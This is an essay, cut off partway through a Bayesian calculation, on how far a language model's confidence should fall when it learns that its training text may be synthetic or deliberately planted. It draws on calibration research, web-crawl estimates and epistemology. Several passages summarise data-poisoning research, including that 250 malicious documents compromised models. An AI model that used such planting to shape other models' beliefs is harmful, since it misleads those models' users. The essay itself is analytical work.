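# When awareness of synthetic training data should lower a language model's confidence in what it learned

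## Synthetic text in training data and what a model can know about it

A large language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it, most of which comes from the web. Language models now write a sizeable part of the web. Much of what they write is accurate, but some of it is wrong, and a small amount exists only to make future models believe a particular claim. A model can learn this about its own training text from a user or from the training text itself. It then has to decide what to do with a belief whose source may be poor, which is an old problem in the theory of knowledge.

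"Synthetic text" here means any text that an AI system wrote, whether true or false. A model's "belief" is a claim that the model consistently relies on in its answers and actions, whether or not the model is conscious. "Provenance" is where a piece of training text came from and how it was produced.

### How a model acquires beliefs

Training software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software then adjusts the model's parameters (often billions of numerical settings) to make the token that did come next slightly more probable. The penalty for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 after "The capital of France is", the penalty is 0.69; at 0.99, it is 0.01. The formula does not take into account whether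 the text is true, so if every page in the collection gave the capital as Lyon, predicting "Lyon" would lower the penalty.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on biographies of made-up people. The biographies were built from sentence templates, and each gave a birthplace, an employer and four other facts. The model first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common. It then showed no progress for a long stretch before it began to link particular facts to particular people. It could complete sentences whose wording it had never seen used for a given person, so it must have stored the facts separately from the sentences that stated them. The paper describes training as lossy compression, in which the parameters keep part of the information in the text and lose the rest.

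Most information about where a claim came from is lost in training, and the model keeps no record matching claims to source documents. Some traces may survive, such as an association between a claim and the style of text it tended to appear in, but they provide much less information than a list of sources would.

Even researchers who have the training text struggle to trace what a model learned to its source. Where in its training data a model learned something "remains an open research question", according to *NanoKnow* (2026). Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) studied a narrow version of the problem in *DataDignity*. They trained models further on 3,537 fabricated Wikipedia-style articles, collected the models' answers, and used separate ranking tools to pick out the articles that best supported each answer. These tools could search the articles, which a model answering from memory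 cannot do because it has only its parameters. Outsiders often can't search the training text either, because developers tend to conceal what they trained on, as the survey *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) notes.

Asking a model why it believes something is a doubtful way to find out. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a model that is shown a document and asked for France's capital. The model answers "Paris" whether the document supports that answer or is irrelevant, but it attributes the answer to the document in the first case and to its own knowledge in the second. The paper tests the hypothesis that the model produces these reports by checking whether the finished answer fits what it knows, without any record of how it reached the answer. If so, a model's account of why it believes something is a guess made when it is asked.

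Researchers can estimate how much text supports a model's belief. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed an open model, OLMo, through six stages of training and found that a fact's frequency in the training text strongly predicted whether the model could recall it. The date of the Battle of Waterloo appears in an enormous number of documents, while a detail of some small town's tax history, if the model has it at all, probably appears in only a handful.

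### Three readings of confidence

A model's confidence is the probability it gives to a claim, and there are three common ways to read it.

The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to look at its token probabilities, for example by asking for the year of an event and checking how much probability the model puts on "1783". *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that this is the only measure built into how a language model works. Another way is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. A third is to train a probe, a small statistical model that estimates from the language model's internal states how likely its answer is to be right.

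Any of these can be well or badly calibrated. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a model is calibrated, about 80% of the claims it holds with 80% confidence are true. Researchers commonly measure calibration by grouping answers by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averaging those gaps, with more weight for groups that contain more answers.

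A model's stated confidence can differ from the confidence a probe reads from it. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared the two on questions about future events. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4.4 percentage points for the probe and 9.3 for the stated percentages. Forecasts that the model put at 93% came true 70% of the time, and those it put at 75% came true only 44% of the time. Yet both measures were about equally good at ranking right forecasts above wrong ones, so the stated percentages were informative despite being poorly calibrated. These results cover one model and one kind of question, and no measure is best in general. Earlier studies disagree about whether stated or token confidence is better calibrated, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the result can reverse depending on the method of measurement, even for identical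 answers.

The percentage a model states as its confidence reflects more than its token probabilities. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) intervened on a model's internal states and found that it forms an estimate of confidence right after answering, stores it, and retrieves it when asked how confident it is. The stored estimate explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not.

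When a model is warned about its training data and lowers its stated confidence from 90% to 60%, its estimate may have changed, or only its wording. High confidence is also weak evidence that a belief rests on a lot of training text. In the experiment with made-up people, Zucchet and colleagues found that as soon as the model learned facts about some people, it began making overconfident predictions about others who were not in its training data.

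### Web text, rewrites and planted documents

Synthetic text gets into training data by three routes, and they give quite different grounds for doubt.

Most synthetic text in training data is unlabelled AI writing from the web, such as product pages, blog posts, news summaries and advice. Nobody put it there with a future model in mind. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) study this incidental text in *SynthSentry* and assume no adversary. In their view, anyone who uses a large crawl has to presume that it contains an unknown amount of AI writing.

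Developers also add synthetic text on purpose. They may have a model reword trusted sources, such as textbooks or encyclopedia entries, to vary how the same facts are expressed, and some train models wholly on synthetic text. A faithful rewrite is as reliable as its original, so the reliability of text reworded from trusted sources depends on how faithful the rewriting is. *SlopShape* (2026) offers indirect evidence. In that study, a model reworded 1,450 of its own blog posts under instructions to keep every claim, fact and link. On average, 73% of a post's 13-word sequences no longer appeared verbatim, and in a check of every pair, 98.2% of the reworded posts still made all the original claims. Commercial blog posts are easier to reword than a chemistry textbook, and a model has little to misunderstand in its own prose, so this figure is probably higher than it would be for textbooks or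 encyclopedia entries.

A planted document is one that somebody puts into training data to make the model believe a particular claim. It may come from a propagandist, a company, or a researcher studying implanted facts (claims, usually false, that experimenters have trained a model to believe). The fabricated articles in *DataDignity* are similar, but their purpose was to test source-tracing. A small number of documents can change a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 malicious documents compromised both 600-million-parameter and 13-billion-parameter models, although the larger models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

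### How common AI writing is in web crawls

Visokay, Pan and colleagues made the most careful estimate of how much of the web contains AI text in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (October 2026). They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots by Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose archive of the public web is a main source of training text. They ran an AI-text detector on every page and a second one on the English pages. They corrected for the detectors' mistakes by treating almost every detection on pages from before 2022 as false and using texts of known authorship to estimate how much AI writing the detectors miss. They estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, and that this share had been rising by some 8 percentage points a year since January 2025.

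The share varied widely around the average. It was 32.8% on pages only in English and 17.0% on pages with no English. It was 29.5% on .com addresses, 14.6% on .org, and about 6% on both .edu and .gov. Sites that few others link to had more than twice the share of the best-connected sites.

In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (August 2026), Bestvater, Smith and colleagues reported a much lower figure, 10% of a random sample of 10,000 English pages from July. Their figures varied by domain in the same way, with about 9% for .com in samples from 2026, 4.6% for .org and around 1% for .edu and .gov. At the high end, the marketing agency Graphite put the figure at about half, flat since early 2025, in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (May 2026).

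Much of the spread comes from what each group counted. Graphite looked only at dated English articles and measured what share of each quarter's new ones were mostly AI-written. A crawl also picks up older pages that are still online, such as those from 2009, and these lower the share. When the Pew team kept only pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, their estimate rose from 10% to 35%. The 35% is less precise than it looks. Pew Research Center explains in its account of the method that only 10–15% of pages carry a date in their code, and those pages are not a random subset.

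Detector error accounts for some of the rest. Graphite found error rates mostly below 2% for its three detectors, but it tested them on model-written articles that no human had edited. The Pew team reported the raw share of pages that one detector flagged. Visokay and colleagues found that the same detector caught only 72% of fully AI-written English text and about 36% of such text in other languages.

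Misses of that size don't fully explain the gap between Pew's 10% and the 32.8% for English-only pages. If a third of pages contain AI text and the detector catches 72% of them, it should flag nearly a quarter of all pages. Two other differences probably matter. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, a filter that the Pew account does not mention, and in their data AI writing was twice as common on long pages as on short ones. They also seem to have run the detector at a looser setting, since it flagged 4.5% of their English-only pages from before 2022, compared with about 1% in Pew's early samples. It is unclear how much each difference contributes. Probably between a tenth and a third of English pages in a mid-2026 crawl contain AI writing, and a larger share of recent pages do. Developers filter and reweight the crawl before training, so the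 share in a model's training text could lie outside that range.

### Synthetic text and false text

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found no clear evidence that AI writing has made the web less accurate, though 75% of American adults in its survey leaned towards the view that it has. The researchers, from Stanford, Imperial College London and the Internet Archive, drew monthly samples of newly archived English websites from August 2022 to May 2025, a period in which the AI-written or AI-assisted share rose from almost nothing to about 35%. A language model extracted up to five checkable claims from each site, and 50 people looked for evidence and marked each claim as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking enough evidence. The correlation between the monthly share of AI writing and refuted claims was −0.19 (p = 0.27), which is slightly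 negative and well within the range of chance.

The study failed to find an effect, but its test was fairly blunt. With about 33 monthly data points, a correlation must reach about a third to be significant, so the study could have missed a modest rise in errors. It also compared months with each other rather than directly comparing AI-written pages with human ones. A fabricated detail that nobody can check would be classed as "not enough evidence" and would not raise the error rate, yet obscure details are where one would most expect a model to make things up. Research on "model collapse" suggests that models trained on the output of earlier models, generation after generation, lose rare facts while staying fluent. Myakala and colleagues take that danger seriously, though contamination caused no loss of accuracy in their own small-scale check.

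The label "synthetic" is weak evidence about whether a sentence is true. A page on the boiling point of water is about equally reliable whether a person or a model wrote it. The label matters more for claims that few people could have checked, and most when someone also had a reason to plant them.

### Two kinds of awareness

Suppose a model is 90% confident that Harnwick, a town invented for this example, abolished its salt toll in 1783. Its only sources are twelve training documents, which all give that date. The model completes sentences about when the toll ended with "1783", but it cannot list the documents.

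In one version of the story, the model learns that about a quarter of the pages in its web crawl contain AI writing. This figure describes the whole corpus and bears on Harnwick no more than on any other topic the model learned about from the web. The relevant figure is the contamination share for this topic, the fraction of the training text on Harnwick's toll that is synthetic or planted. The overall figure is a poor guide to this share because pages on an obscure subject often copy one another. If the twelve documents were independent draws from the web, about three would contain AI writing, but all twelve could descend from one AI-written post or from one scholar's article on the town archives.

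In the other version, the model learns that somebody wrote all twelve documents and added them to the training data to make models believe the toll was abolished in 1783. The contamination share for the topic is now 100%, and the model knows which belief is affected, so it has no new reason to doubt the date of Waterloo. It also has no evidence that the toll survived 1783, since people sometimes plant true claims.

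## How learning that a source is unreliable undercuts a belief

If a model is 90% sure that the Harnwick toll ended in 1783 and then learns that somebody planted all twelve of its Harnwick documents, it should become less sure, even though it has learned nothing about when the toll ended. Philosophers call this information a defeater because it removes some or all of the support for a belief. They disagree about whether this kind of defeater can affect a believer who doesn't know where the belief came from, as is usual for a language model.

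### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

The philosopher John Pollock used the example of a coloured light to distinguish undercutting from rebutting defeaters. An object looks red to you, which is normally a good reason to believe that it is red. You then learn that a red lamp is shining on it, and that red light can make things look red when they are not. You should stop inferring the object's colour from its look, but you have no reason to think that it is some other colour, since red things look red under red light too. The information about the lamp is an undercutting defeater because it removes the support for the belief but leaves open whether the belief is true. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the belief is false, such as a friend's report that the object looked white in daylight.

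In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock says that when P is a reason to believe Q, an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that P would be true only if Q were. Here P is that the object looks red, and Q is that it is red. In ordinary light, the object probably wouldn't look red unless it were red, but under the lamp it would look red even if it were white.

In the model's case, P is the evidence that its training documents give 1783 as the year the toll ended, and Q is the belief that the toll did end that year. If the toll had really ended in 1790, twelve historians who had each visited the town archive would probably have written 1790, but someone who wanted models to believe 1783 would still have written 1783. Learning that the documents were planted is therefore an undercutting defeater, because it gives the model reason to doubt that the date in them depends on when the toll ended.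 A toll-keeper's account book with receipts from 1786 would be a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence that the toll continued after 1783.

The receipts count directly against 1783, while learning that the twelve documents were planted should only return the model to roughly the confidence it would have had without reading them. That confidence would be low, since the toll could have ended in any of a hundred or so years, but 1783 would be no less likely than 1782 or 1790. One honest document that gave 1783 could then restore much of the lost confidence. If the model had seen the receipts, it would also need some explanation of them.

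Defeat can be partial, as McGrath notes in *Undercutting Defeat* (2021). For example, news that a quarter of web pages contain AI writing only partly undercuts the model's belief about the toll. AI systems often repeat dates from older text, so the date on an AI-written page may still depend loosely on when the toll ended. One piece of news can also both undercut and rebut a belief. If the model learns that experimenters planted the documents, and that experimenters who plant claims usually choose false ones, it loses its support for 1783 and gains some evidence against that date.

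### Whether the believer has to know the source

Scott Sturgeon, in *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar*, argues that Pollock's account is incomplete. His main example is a woman who tastes some milk to check whether it has gone off. Like most people, she judges milk more by smell than by taste, but she thinks that smell plays no part. Someone she trusts then tells her that her nose is blocked and that she is having random smell hallucinations. She goes on believing that the milk is fine, and Sturgeon thinks she is right to, because as far as she can tell, her belief didn't depend on smell. But she meets Pollock's condition for an undercutting defeater, since she now has reason to think that the milk could smell fine to her even if it were sour.

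Sturgeon concludes that learning a source is unreliable undercuts a belief only if the believer thinks the belief came from that source. By the same rule, it undercuts the belief even when the believer is wrong about the source. If the taster heard that her sense of taste was unreliable, she ought to doubt the milk because she thinks she relied on taste, although she hardly did. A rebutting defeater doesn't depend on what the believer thinks the belief is based on. If she sees the milk curdle in her tea, she should change her mind either way.

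He supports this with a thought experiment by Dorothy Edgington. A burglar is about to check a house for an alarm and will break in only if he sees none. Before he looks, he thinks he will probably break in if there is no alarm and probably won't if there is one. Then he looks and seems to see an alarm. He should now think himself equally unlikely to break in whether the alarm is real or a dummy, because a real alarm could deter him only through his looking, and he has finished looking. To reason like this, he must have registered that his belief about the alarm came from looking. Sturgeon thinks philosophers had largely failed to notice this step because people take it so routinely when they see things. Ordinary training of a language model has no step that registers where a belief came from, which is why the model can't list its sources.

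Giacomo Melis defends a similar account, first in *Understanding Undermining Defeat* (2014) and then in *Undermining Defeat and Propositional Justification* (2016). In one of his examples, Adam says that Paul McCartney was the drummer of the Beatles, and you come to believe on his word that McCartney played in the band. Lauren then tells you that Adam knows little about pop music. Her remark undercuts your belief only because you take it to have come from Adam. If you had got it from somebody else, Adam's ignorance wouldn't matter. (The belief is true, as it happens, although Adam was wrong about the drums.)

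Melis does not require you to think consciously about the source. When you read the time off your watch, you are committed to the view that your belief came from the watch and that the watch is reliable, and you would probably say so if pressed. He also allows that a generally good source can fail once, as when a logician finds a mistake in one proof by someone who is usually good at proofs. The equivalent for a model would be one bad batch of documents in otherwise carefully prepared training data, which is a poor reason to distrust the rest.

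When a believer doesn't know where a belief came from, Melis's verdict depends on what it takes to justify a belief. Externalists hold that a reliable source can justify a belief even if the believer knows nothing about the source. Melis argues that learning the source is unreliable does defeat this kind of justification, because an idealised version of the believer who knew the source would have to give the belief up. Internalists hold that only things the believer is aware of can justify a belief. On their view, the unknown source never justified the belief, so learning that it is unreliable doesn't defeat any justification.

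In *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters* (2018), Albert Casullo rejects Sturgeon's objection. He imagines someone with equally strong support for a claim and for its negation, and asks whether this person must believe that the support on each side is equally strong before one side can defeat the other. If not, Casullo sees no reason why undercutting should need an extra belief when rebutting does not. McGrath agrees that rebutting needs no extra belief, because otherwise it would be hard to explain how young children, who have no views about the strength of their evidence, could have a belief rebutted. But he thinks Sturgeon is right about some undercutters and wrong about others.

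McGrath divides beliefs by whether the believer inferred them. He borrows Sturgeon's example of a pollster who asks 1,000 Texans how they will vote. She finds that 87% say Republican and infers that about 87% of Texans will vote that way. Then she learns that the respondents chose their answers by flipping a coin. She can see that her inference no longer holds without thinking about her own mind. The milk taster came to believe that the milk was fine by smelling it, without making an inference, so a doubt about smell affects her belief only if she also thinks that the belief came from smell. McGrath calls the milk taster's case "higher-order" defeat because it depends on evidence about how well she formed her belief.

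Beliefs we form because someone told us something are harder to classify. If a speaker's word justifies a belief directly, with no inference, then learning that the speaker was lying would undercut the belief only once you had thought about how you came to hold it. McGrath finds this implausible, because pointing out that a liar could easily have said the same thing if it were false seems enough to undercut the belief. He takes this as a reason to think that we infer what we learn from others, reasoning that the speaker said it and her word is a good guide, so it's probably true.

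*Dualism about undercutting defeat* (2024) offers a way to settle the dispute. A person can fall short of rationality by responding badly to her reasons or by holding attitudes that don't fit together, and whether undercutting requires a belief about sources depends on which failing is at issue. The milk taster's attitudes fit together, but she may still be responding badly to her reasons, and Pollock's side has the better case on that question.

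### A model with no view of its sources

A language model can be in the pollster's position or in something like the milk taster's. If a user pastes the twelve documents into a conversation, the model can infer the date from them, and a warning that they are fabricated bears directly on that inference. A model that learns the date in training keeps the conclusion that the date is 1783, but not the premise that twelve documents give that date.

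Suppose such a model is told that twelve particular web pages are fabricated, has no information that it trained on them, and stays at 90%. On Pollock's definition it has probably made a mistake, since its confidence does come from those pages. On Sturgeon's account it has made no mistake, because it doesn't connect its date with the pages. On Melis's account the belief has lost its support in the externalist sense, although the model can't tell that it has. On both Sturgeon's and Melis's accounts, a developer who wants the model to do better would need to give it some reason to think its belief came from the pages, as well as warning it about them.

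That reason can be fairly weak. In a note to *Pollock on defeasible reasons* (2014), Sturgeon says it is enough to believe that your view probably rests on the source. A model can often infer this. It can know that it is a language model and that it learned almost everything it knows about small towns from training text. If it then learns that somebody planted every document about Harnwick's toll in that text, it can infer that its date for the toll came from planted documents, even if it remembers none of them. It can't infer this if it learns only that some unspecified part of its training data was planted.

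Under Sturgeon's rule, a mistaken view about the source undercuts a belief just as much as a correct one, so a user could talk a model out of a well-supported belief by persuading it that the belief came from planted documents. The model can reject this claim about the date of Waterloo because one person is very unlikely to have planted so many documents. It can't use that argument for Harnwick, so it has to judge how far to trust the user.

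Melis concludes that creatures incapable of reflection can have a belief rebutted but never undercut. If he is right, a model would need some capacity to think about its own beliefs before any warning about sources could work. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues provide relevant evidence from animals in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, for which they gave chimpanzees clues about where food was. In one experiment, which 404 Media describes in *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*, the apes then learned that a clue was worthless, for example because the food they had seen in a box was a picture or the rattle they had heard came from a stone. They changed their choice more often than when nothing had discredited the clue.

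McGrath's account can explain the chimpanzees' behavior without assuming that they reflect on the sources of their beliefs. An ape that infers food from a rattle can drop the inference when it sees the stone, without thinking about its own beliefs. Frank Hofmann, in *Rational belief, reflection, and undercutting defeat*, also denies that undercutters show that one must have the concept of a belief to respond to reasons. Melis has moved some way toward this view. In *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively* (2025), he and Blakey defend the idea that a rational belief doesn't require an ability to identify the evidence for it. So a model may be able to respond well to a discredited document without much self-knowledge, if the document is in its context. But the chimpanzees had met the clue only moments before they learned that it was worthless, so their success is weak evidence about a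 belief whose source is no longer available.

### Fake barns and unknown contamination

A model can also be trained on planted documents without ever being told about them. Alvin Goldman (1976) describes a similar case in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*. Henry is driving through the countryside when he sees a barn and says that it is a barn. His eyesight is excellent, he has a clear view, and he is right. But the district is full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look exactly like barns from the road, and Henry doesn't know about them. Goldman expects most of us to say that Henry knows it's a barn until we hear about the fakes, and then to take it back.

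Goldman's explanation is that Henry knows he is looking at a barn only if he can tell his actual situation apart from any relevant situation in which the object isn't a barn. The possibility of a papier-mâché front is too far-fetched to be relevant when there are no fakes nearby, but it becomes relevant when fakes are all around, and Henry can't rule it out from the road. Goldman also points out that Henry has the same evidence in both cases.

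If rational confidence depends on the evidence a person has, then Henry may be as confident among the fakes as anywhere else. But if his son reads aloud from a guidebook that most of the barns in this district are fakes, Henry should become much less confident, even though he is looking at the same real barn. Simon Graf (2025), in *The No Defeater Clause*, describes the difference in terms of evidence. Fakes Henry has never heard of are a defeater outside his evidence, and philosophers have traditionally held that such defeaters threaten knowledge but not justified belief. Once he has heard the guidebook, the defeater is part of his evidence and counts against his justification too.

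A model with no indication that its training data contains planted documents is like Henry before the guidebook. Its 90% confidence in the date may be reasonable given its evidence, even if that confidence doesn't amount to knowledge. Its developers may know about the planting and have good reason to worry, but that gives the model no reason to change its answer until somebody tells it.

Graf discusses in-between cases, where people lack a defeater they ought to have, such as an unopened letter with news about a friend's whereabouts. If the letter is on your own desk, you may be at fault for not reading it. If it's on a colleague's desk, you could have read it but didn't have to, and if it's still at the post office, you couldn't have. A model that can search the web but answers a question about Harnwick from memory may be like someone who leaves a letter unopened, at least when the answer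 matters and searching is easy.

A believer can also have a defeater but not think of it. The training text of recent models probably includes accounts of the spread of AI writing. The models can discuss this when asked, but may still ignore it when answering a question about a toll. The information they have is general, like being told that there are fake barns in the country but not in which districts.

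### Forgotten sources

Much like language models, people usually can't trace what they learned at school to its source. They remember that water contains hydrogen, but not who told them. In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman built part of a theory of reasoning on this kind of forgetting.

*Review of Change in View* (Feldman, 1989) sets out Harman's argument against what he calls the foundations theory, on which people should keep track of their original reasons for each belief and drop any belief for which they no longer have adequate reasons. Harman argues that people generally can't remember their reasons, and shouldn't try to, because doing so would fill their minds with information they don't need. The theory would therefore require them to abandon most of what they believe, which he considers implausible. He prefers a coherence theory, on which people should give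 up a belief only when they positively believe that their reasons for it were no good.

Harman's principle is attractive for a language model because the model would have almost no beliefs left if it needed a remembered source for each one. The principle also works well when the model learns that all the Harnwick documents were planted, since it implies that the model should drop that date and keep its other beliefs. It works less well when the model learns that a quarter of web pages contain AI writing. This doesn't show that the reasons for any particular belief were bad, so under the principle every belief would stay as it was. Harman also treats explicit belief as mostly all or nothing, which leaves little room for a modest loss of confidence, but that seems like the right response for an obscure fact that the model learned from the web.

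Some computer programs do keep track of their reasons. Jon Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, defends them against Harman and describes one that he built in the 1970s. Each reason in that program lists claims that must be in the program's set of beliefs and claims that must be absent from it. The conclusion stands as long as both conditions hold. One could enter the Harnwick date as a conclusion that requires the presence of "twelve documents give 1783" and the absence of "somebody planted the documents". If a user then adds that somebody planted the documents, the program removes the date, along with any belief that depended on it and has no other good reason.

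An undercutter is thus easy to apply once the reasons are on record, though updating the record can take a lot of computation. If every reason lists only claims that must be present, the time an update takes grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs involved. If some reasons also require a claim to be absent, as the Harnwick one does, the time grows exponentially in the worst case. But computational difficulty is a doubtful basis for a theory of rationality. In *Harman's hardness arguments* (1991), Elijah Millgram warns against arguing that because one method of revising beliefs is too hard, its rival must be the rational one.

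Feldman makes the most important objection, which is that Harman overlooked a third option. People who have lost their original reason for a belief often acquire a new one. Feldman had forgotten how he learned that Mario Cuomo was the governor of New York, but he knew that he was usually right about who held prominent offices, and that nobody had corrected him lately when he mentioned the governor. That knowledge justified his belief. But suppose he believed that it would be sunny for a family picnic next Sunday, without a forecast or a good record of predicting the weather. He thinks this belief would be unjustified, although Harman's principle would let him keep it.

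Harman's best reply comes from Doyle, who defends the opposing view. On this reply, the lack of any sign that a belief is false is a reason to keep it, and Doyle shows how to add this default reason to his program for every belief. The belief that next Sunday will be sunny would then have a reason behind it. This seems too generous, because that belief has had no chance to go wrong yet, so the lack of any sign against it gives little reason to keep it. The same is true of a model's belief about a date that people hardly ever ask it about.

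Feldman's option is probably more useful for models because it comes in degrees. Developers can measure how often a model is right about well-known battles and how often it is right about small-town taxes, and this record can partly replace the sources that training discarded. Even before any warning about synthetic text on the web, the record would strongly support the date of Waterloo and weakly support the date of the toll. The warning should then have the most effect where the record is poor.

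### People who know that the evidence was invented

Harman relied on experiments in which people kept beliefs after the original evidence for them had been discredited. In the best-known example, *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975), 60 female high school students and then 144 female undergraduates tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters gave them invented scores. According to *Belief Perseverance*, on the website Changing Minds, a third of them heard that they had got 10 out of 25 right, a third 17 and a third 24. The experimenters then explained that they had fixed the scores in advance and assigned them at random.

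The participants accepted this explanation, but those who had "succeeded" still rated their own ability more highly than those who had "failed" did, and expected to do better in future. In the second experiment, observers who watched the whole procedure, including the explanation, also kept much of their first impression of the participant's ability. Ross and colleagues found that participants generally gave up their false views of themselves when the experimenters also described how impressions can outlast the evidence for them.

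These participants seem to have had everything that Sturgeon and Melis require, since they knew about the scores and knew that the scores meant nothing. One possible explanation is that they had found other support for their beliefs in the meantime. A student who hears that she scored 24 may recall how well she understands her friends, and she still has that memory after she learns that the score meant nothing. But she might never have thought it relevant without the score. On this explanation, she sees that the score was worthless but not how much it contributed to her present opinion. The second kind of debriefing may have helped because it drew participants' attention to that contribution.

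Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert found a related effect in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994). Participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, but a later correction stated that the closet had been empty. When asked about the fire, many participants still used the paint and gas to explain what had happened, even though they could recall the correction. Giving the correction immediately rather than later in the story made little difference. The effect was smaller when the messages offered another cause for the fire.

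The correction in this experiment was a rebutter, since the participants learned that the closet was empty. If people keep drawing inferences from a detail they know is false, they may well do the same with one that has merely lost its support. A replacement for the detail helped in the experiment, but an undercutter doesn't provide one. A model could behave similarly, and retraction experiments on models can test this. For example, a model might say that it is no longer sure about 1783 and then, two questions later, explain that trade in Harnwick picked up in the 1780s because the toll had gone.

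### The link and the judgment

An undercutter works only if the believer links the belief to a source and judges that source unreliable on the subject in question. Suppose a model learns that AI-written pages about small-town history are often wrong. It can't apply that judgment to the Harnwick date without some reason to think the date came from such a page. If the model instead learns only that the date came from an AI-written post, it still needs to judge whether the post is reliable, because the post could be a faithful rewording of a historian's article or filler for a travel site.

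News that somebody planted all twelve documents about the toll links the date to its source and provides most of what is needed to judge that source. It should therefore lower confidence in the date much more than a figure for the whole web would. Training that stores provenance could supply the link without outside help. The model could then trace the date to, say, a travel site, but it would still need to find out whether travel sites are reliable on the history of tolls.

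## How far confidence should fall: a worked calculation

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how much confidence a model should give up when its sources may be bad. The calculation requires a description of how the doubtful text was produced, because careless writing, copying and deliberate planting call for very different adjustments, even when the same share of the text is synthetic.

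The arithmetic is easiest with a yes-or-no claim. Let *p* be the claim that Harnwick's salt toll ended before 1790, and suppose a model with no documents on the subject would give *p* a probability of one half.

### One honest document

Bayes' rule is simplest when it is written in odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.5 means odds of 1, and 0.9 means odds of 9. The rule is:

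P(*p* | E) / P(not-*p* | E) = [P(*p*) / P(not-*p*)] × [P(E | *p*) / P(E | not-*p*)]

E is the evidence, here the fact that a document contains *p*. The vertical bar means "given", so P(*p* | E) is the probability of *p* once the model has the evidence. P(*p*) is the prior, the probability of *p* before the evidence. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the evidence is if *p* is true than if it is false.

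Suppose an honest document about the end of the toll contains *p* with probability 0.9 if *p* is true and 0.1 if *p* is false, and otherwise contains the opposite claim. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so one document containing *p* takes the model from even odds to 9 to 1, a confidence of 0.90. Ratios from independent documents multiply, so two such documents take the odds to 81 to 1, and ten take them to about 3.5 billion to 1.

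If a document's content doesn't depend on whether the claim is true, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it doesn't change the odds. An undercutting defeater moves a document's ratio towards 1, and a rebutting defeater is evidence with a ratio below 1.

### Careless writing

Now suppose that 30% of the documents on the subject are noise, and contain *p* half the time whether or not *p* is true. The model can't tell which documents these are. The probability that a given document contains *p* is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78 if *p* is true, and 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22 if it is false. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to about 3.5, and one document now raises the model's confidence in *p* to 0.78 instead of 0.90.

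If ten of these documents all contain *p*, the odds are still more than 300,000 to 1. Noise makes each document weaker evidence, but more documents make up for it. Seven from the noisy collection provide about as much evidence as four honest ones.

Treating synthetic text as a coin flip is also pessimistic, because much of it is accurate. If the 30% were AI-written pages that were right 80% of the time, the ratio would be 6.7, and one document would give a confidence of 0.87.

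*A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensics, has a similar example about testimony. A witness reports the colour of a ball but lies whenever a die shows a six. The possibility of a lie cuts the likelihood ratio of the report from about 13 to about 3.8, so it takes two such reports to match one honest report. The work also compares one extremely strong piece of evidence with ten weaker pieces that together would be equally strong. A small doubt about whether the evidence is genuine greatly weakens the single piece but hardly affects the ten, provided that they are independent.

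### Copying

Suppose instead that all ten pages derive from one honest article. They all repeat what the article says about *p*, whether it is right or wrong. The probability that all ten assert *p* is therefore 0.9 if *p* is true and 0.1 if it is false. The ratio is 9, the same as for one document, so the model's confidence in *p* should be 0.90, not practical certainty.

The model usually won't know whether the pages share an origin. If there is a 50% chance that they do, and otherwise they are independent, the ratio is (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1¹⁰), or about 12.5, which gives a confidence of 0.93. Even a 10% chance of a shared origin lowers the ratio from 3.5 billion to about 40. If *p* is false, ten independent writers will almost never make the same mistake, so nearly all of the risk comes from the case where they copied.

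Copying matters whether people or machines do it, but AI makes it easier to do and harder to spot. The rewording experiment in *SlopShape* changed most of the wording and kept nearly all of the claims, so comparing the wording may not reveal that ten pages have one origin. Pages written by the same AI system may also share an error even if none was copied from another, because the system learned the error once and repeats it.

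### Planting

A planter doesn't leave the content to chance. Let *q* be the probability that somebody made every document on the topic contain *p*, whatever the truth. With probability 1 − *q*, the documents are honest and independent. If the model has *n* documents and all of them contain *p*, the likelihood ratio is:

((1 − *q*) × 0.9ⁿ + *q*) / ((1 − *q*) × 0.1ⁿ + *q*)

The top line is the probability of *n* matching documents if *p* is true. The documents could match because they are honest and all happen to be right, or because somebody planted them. The bottom line is the same probability if *p* is false.

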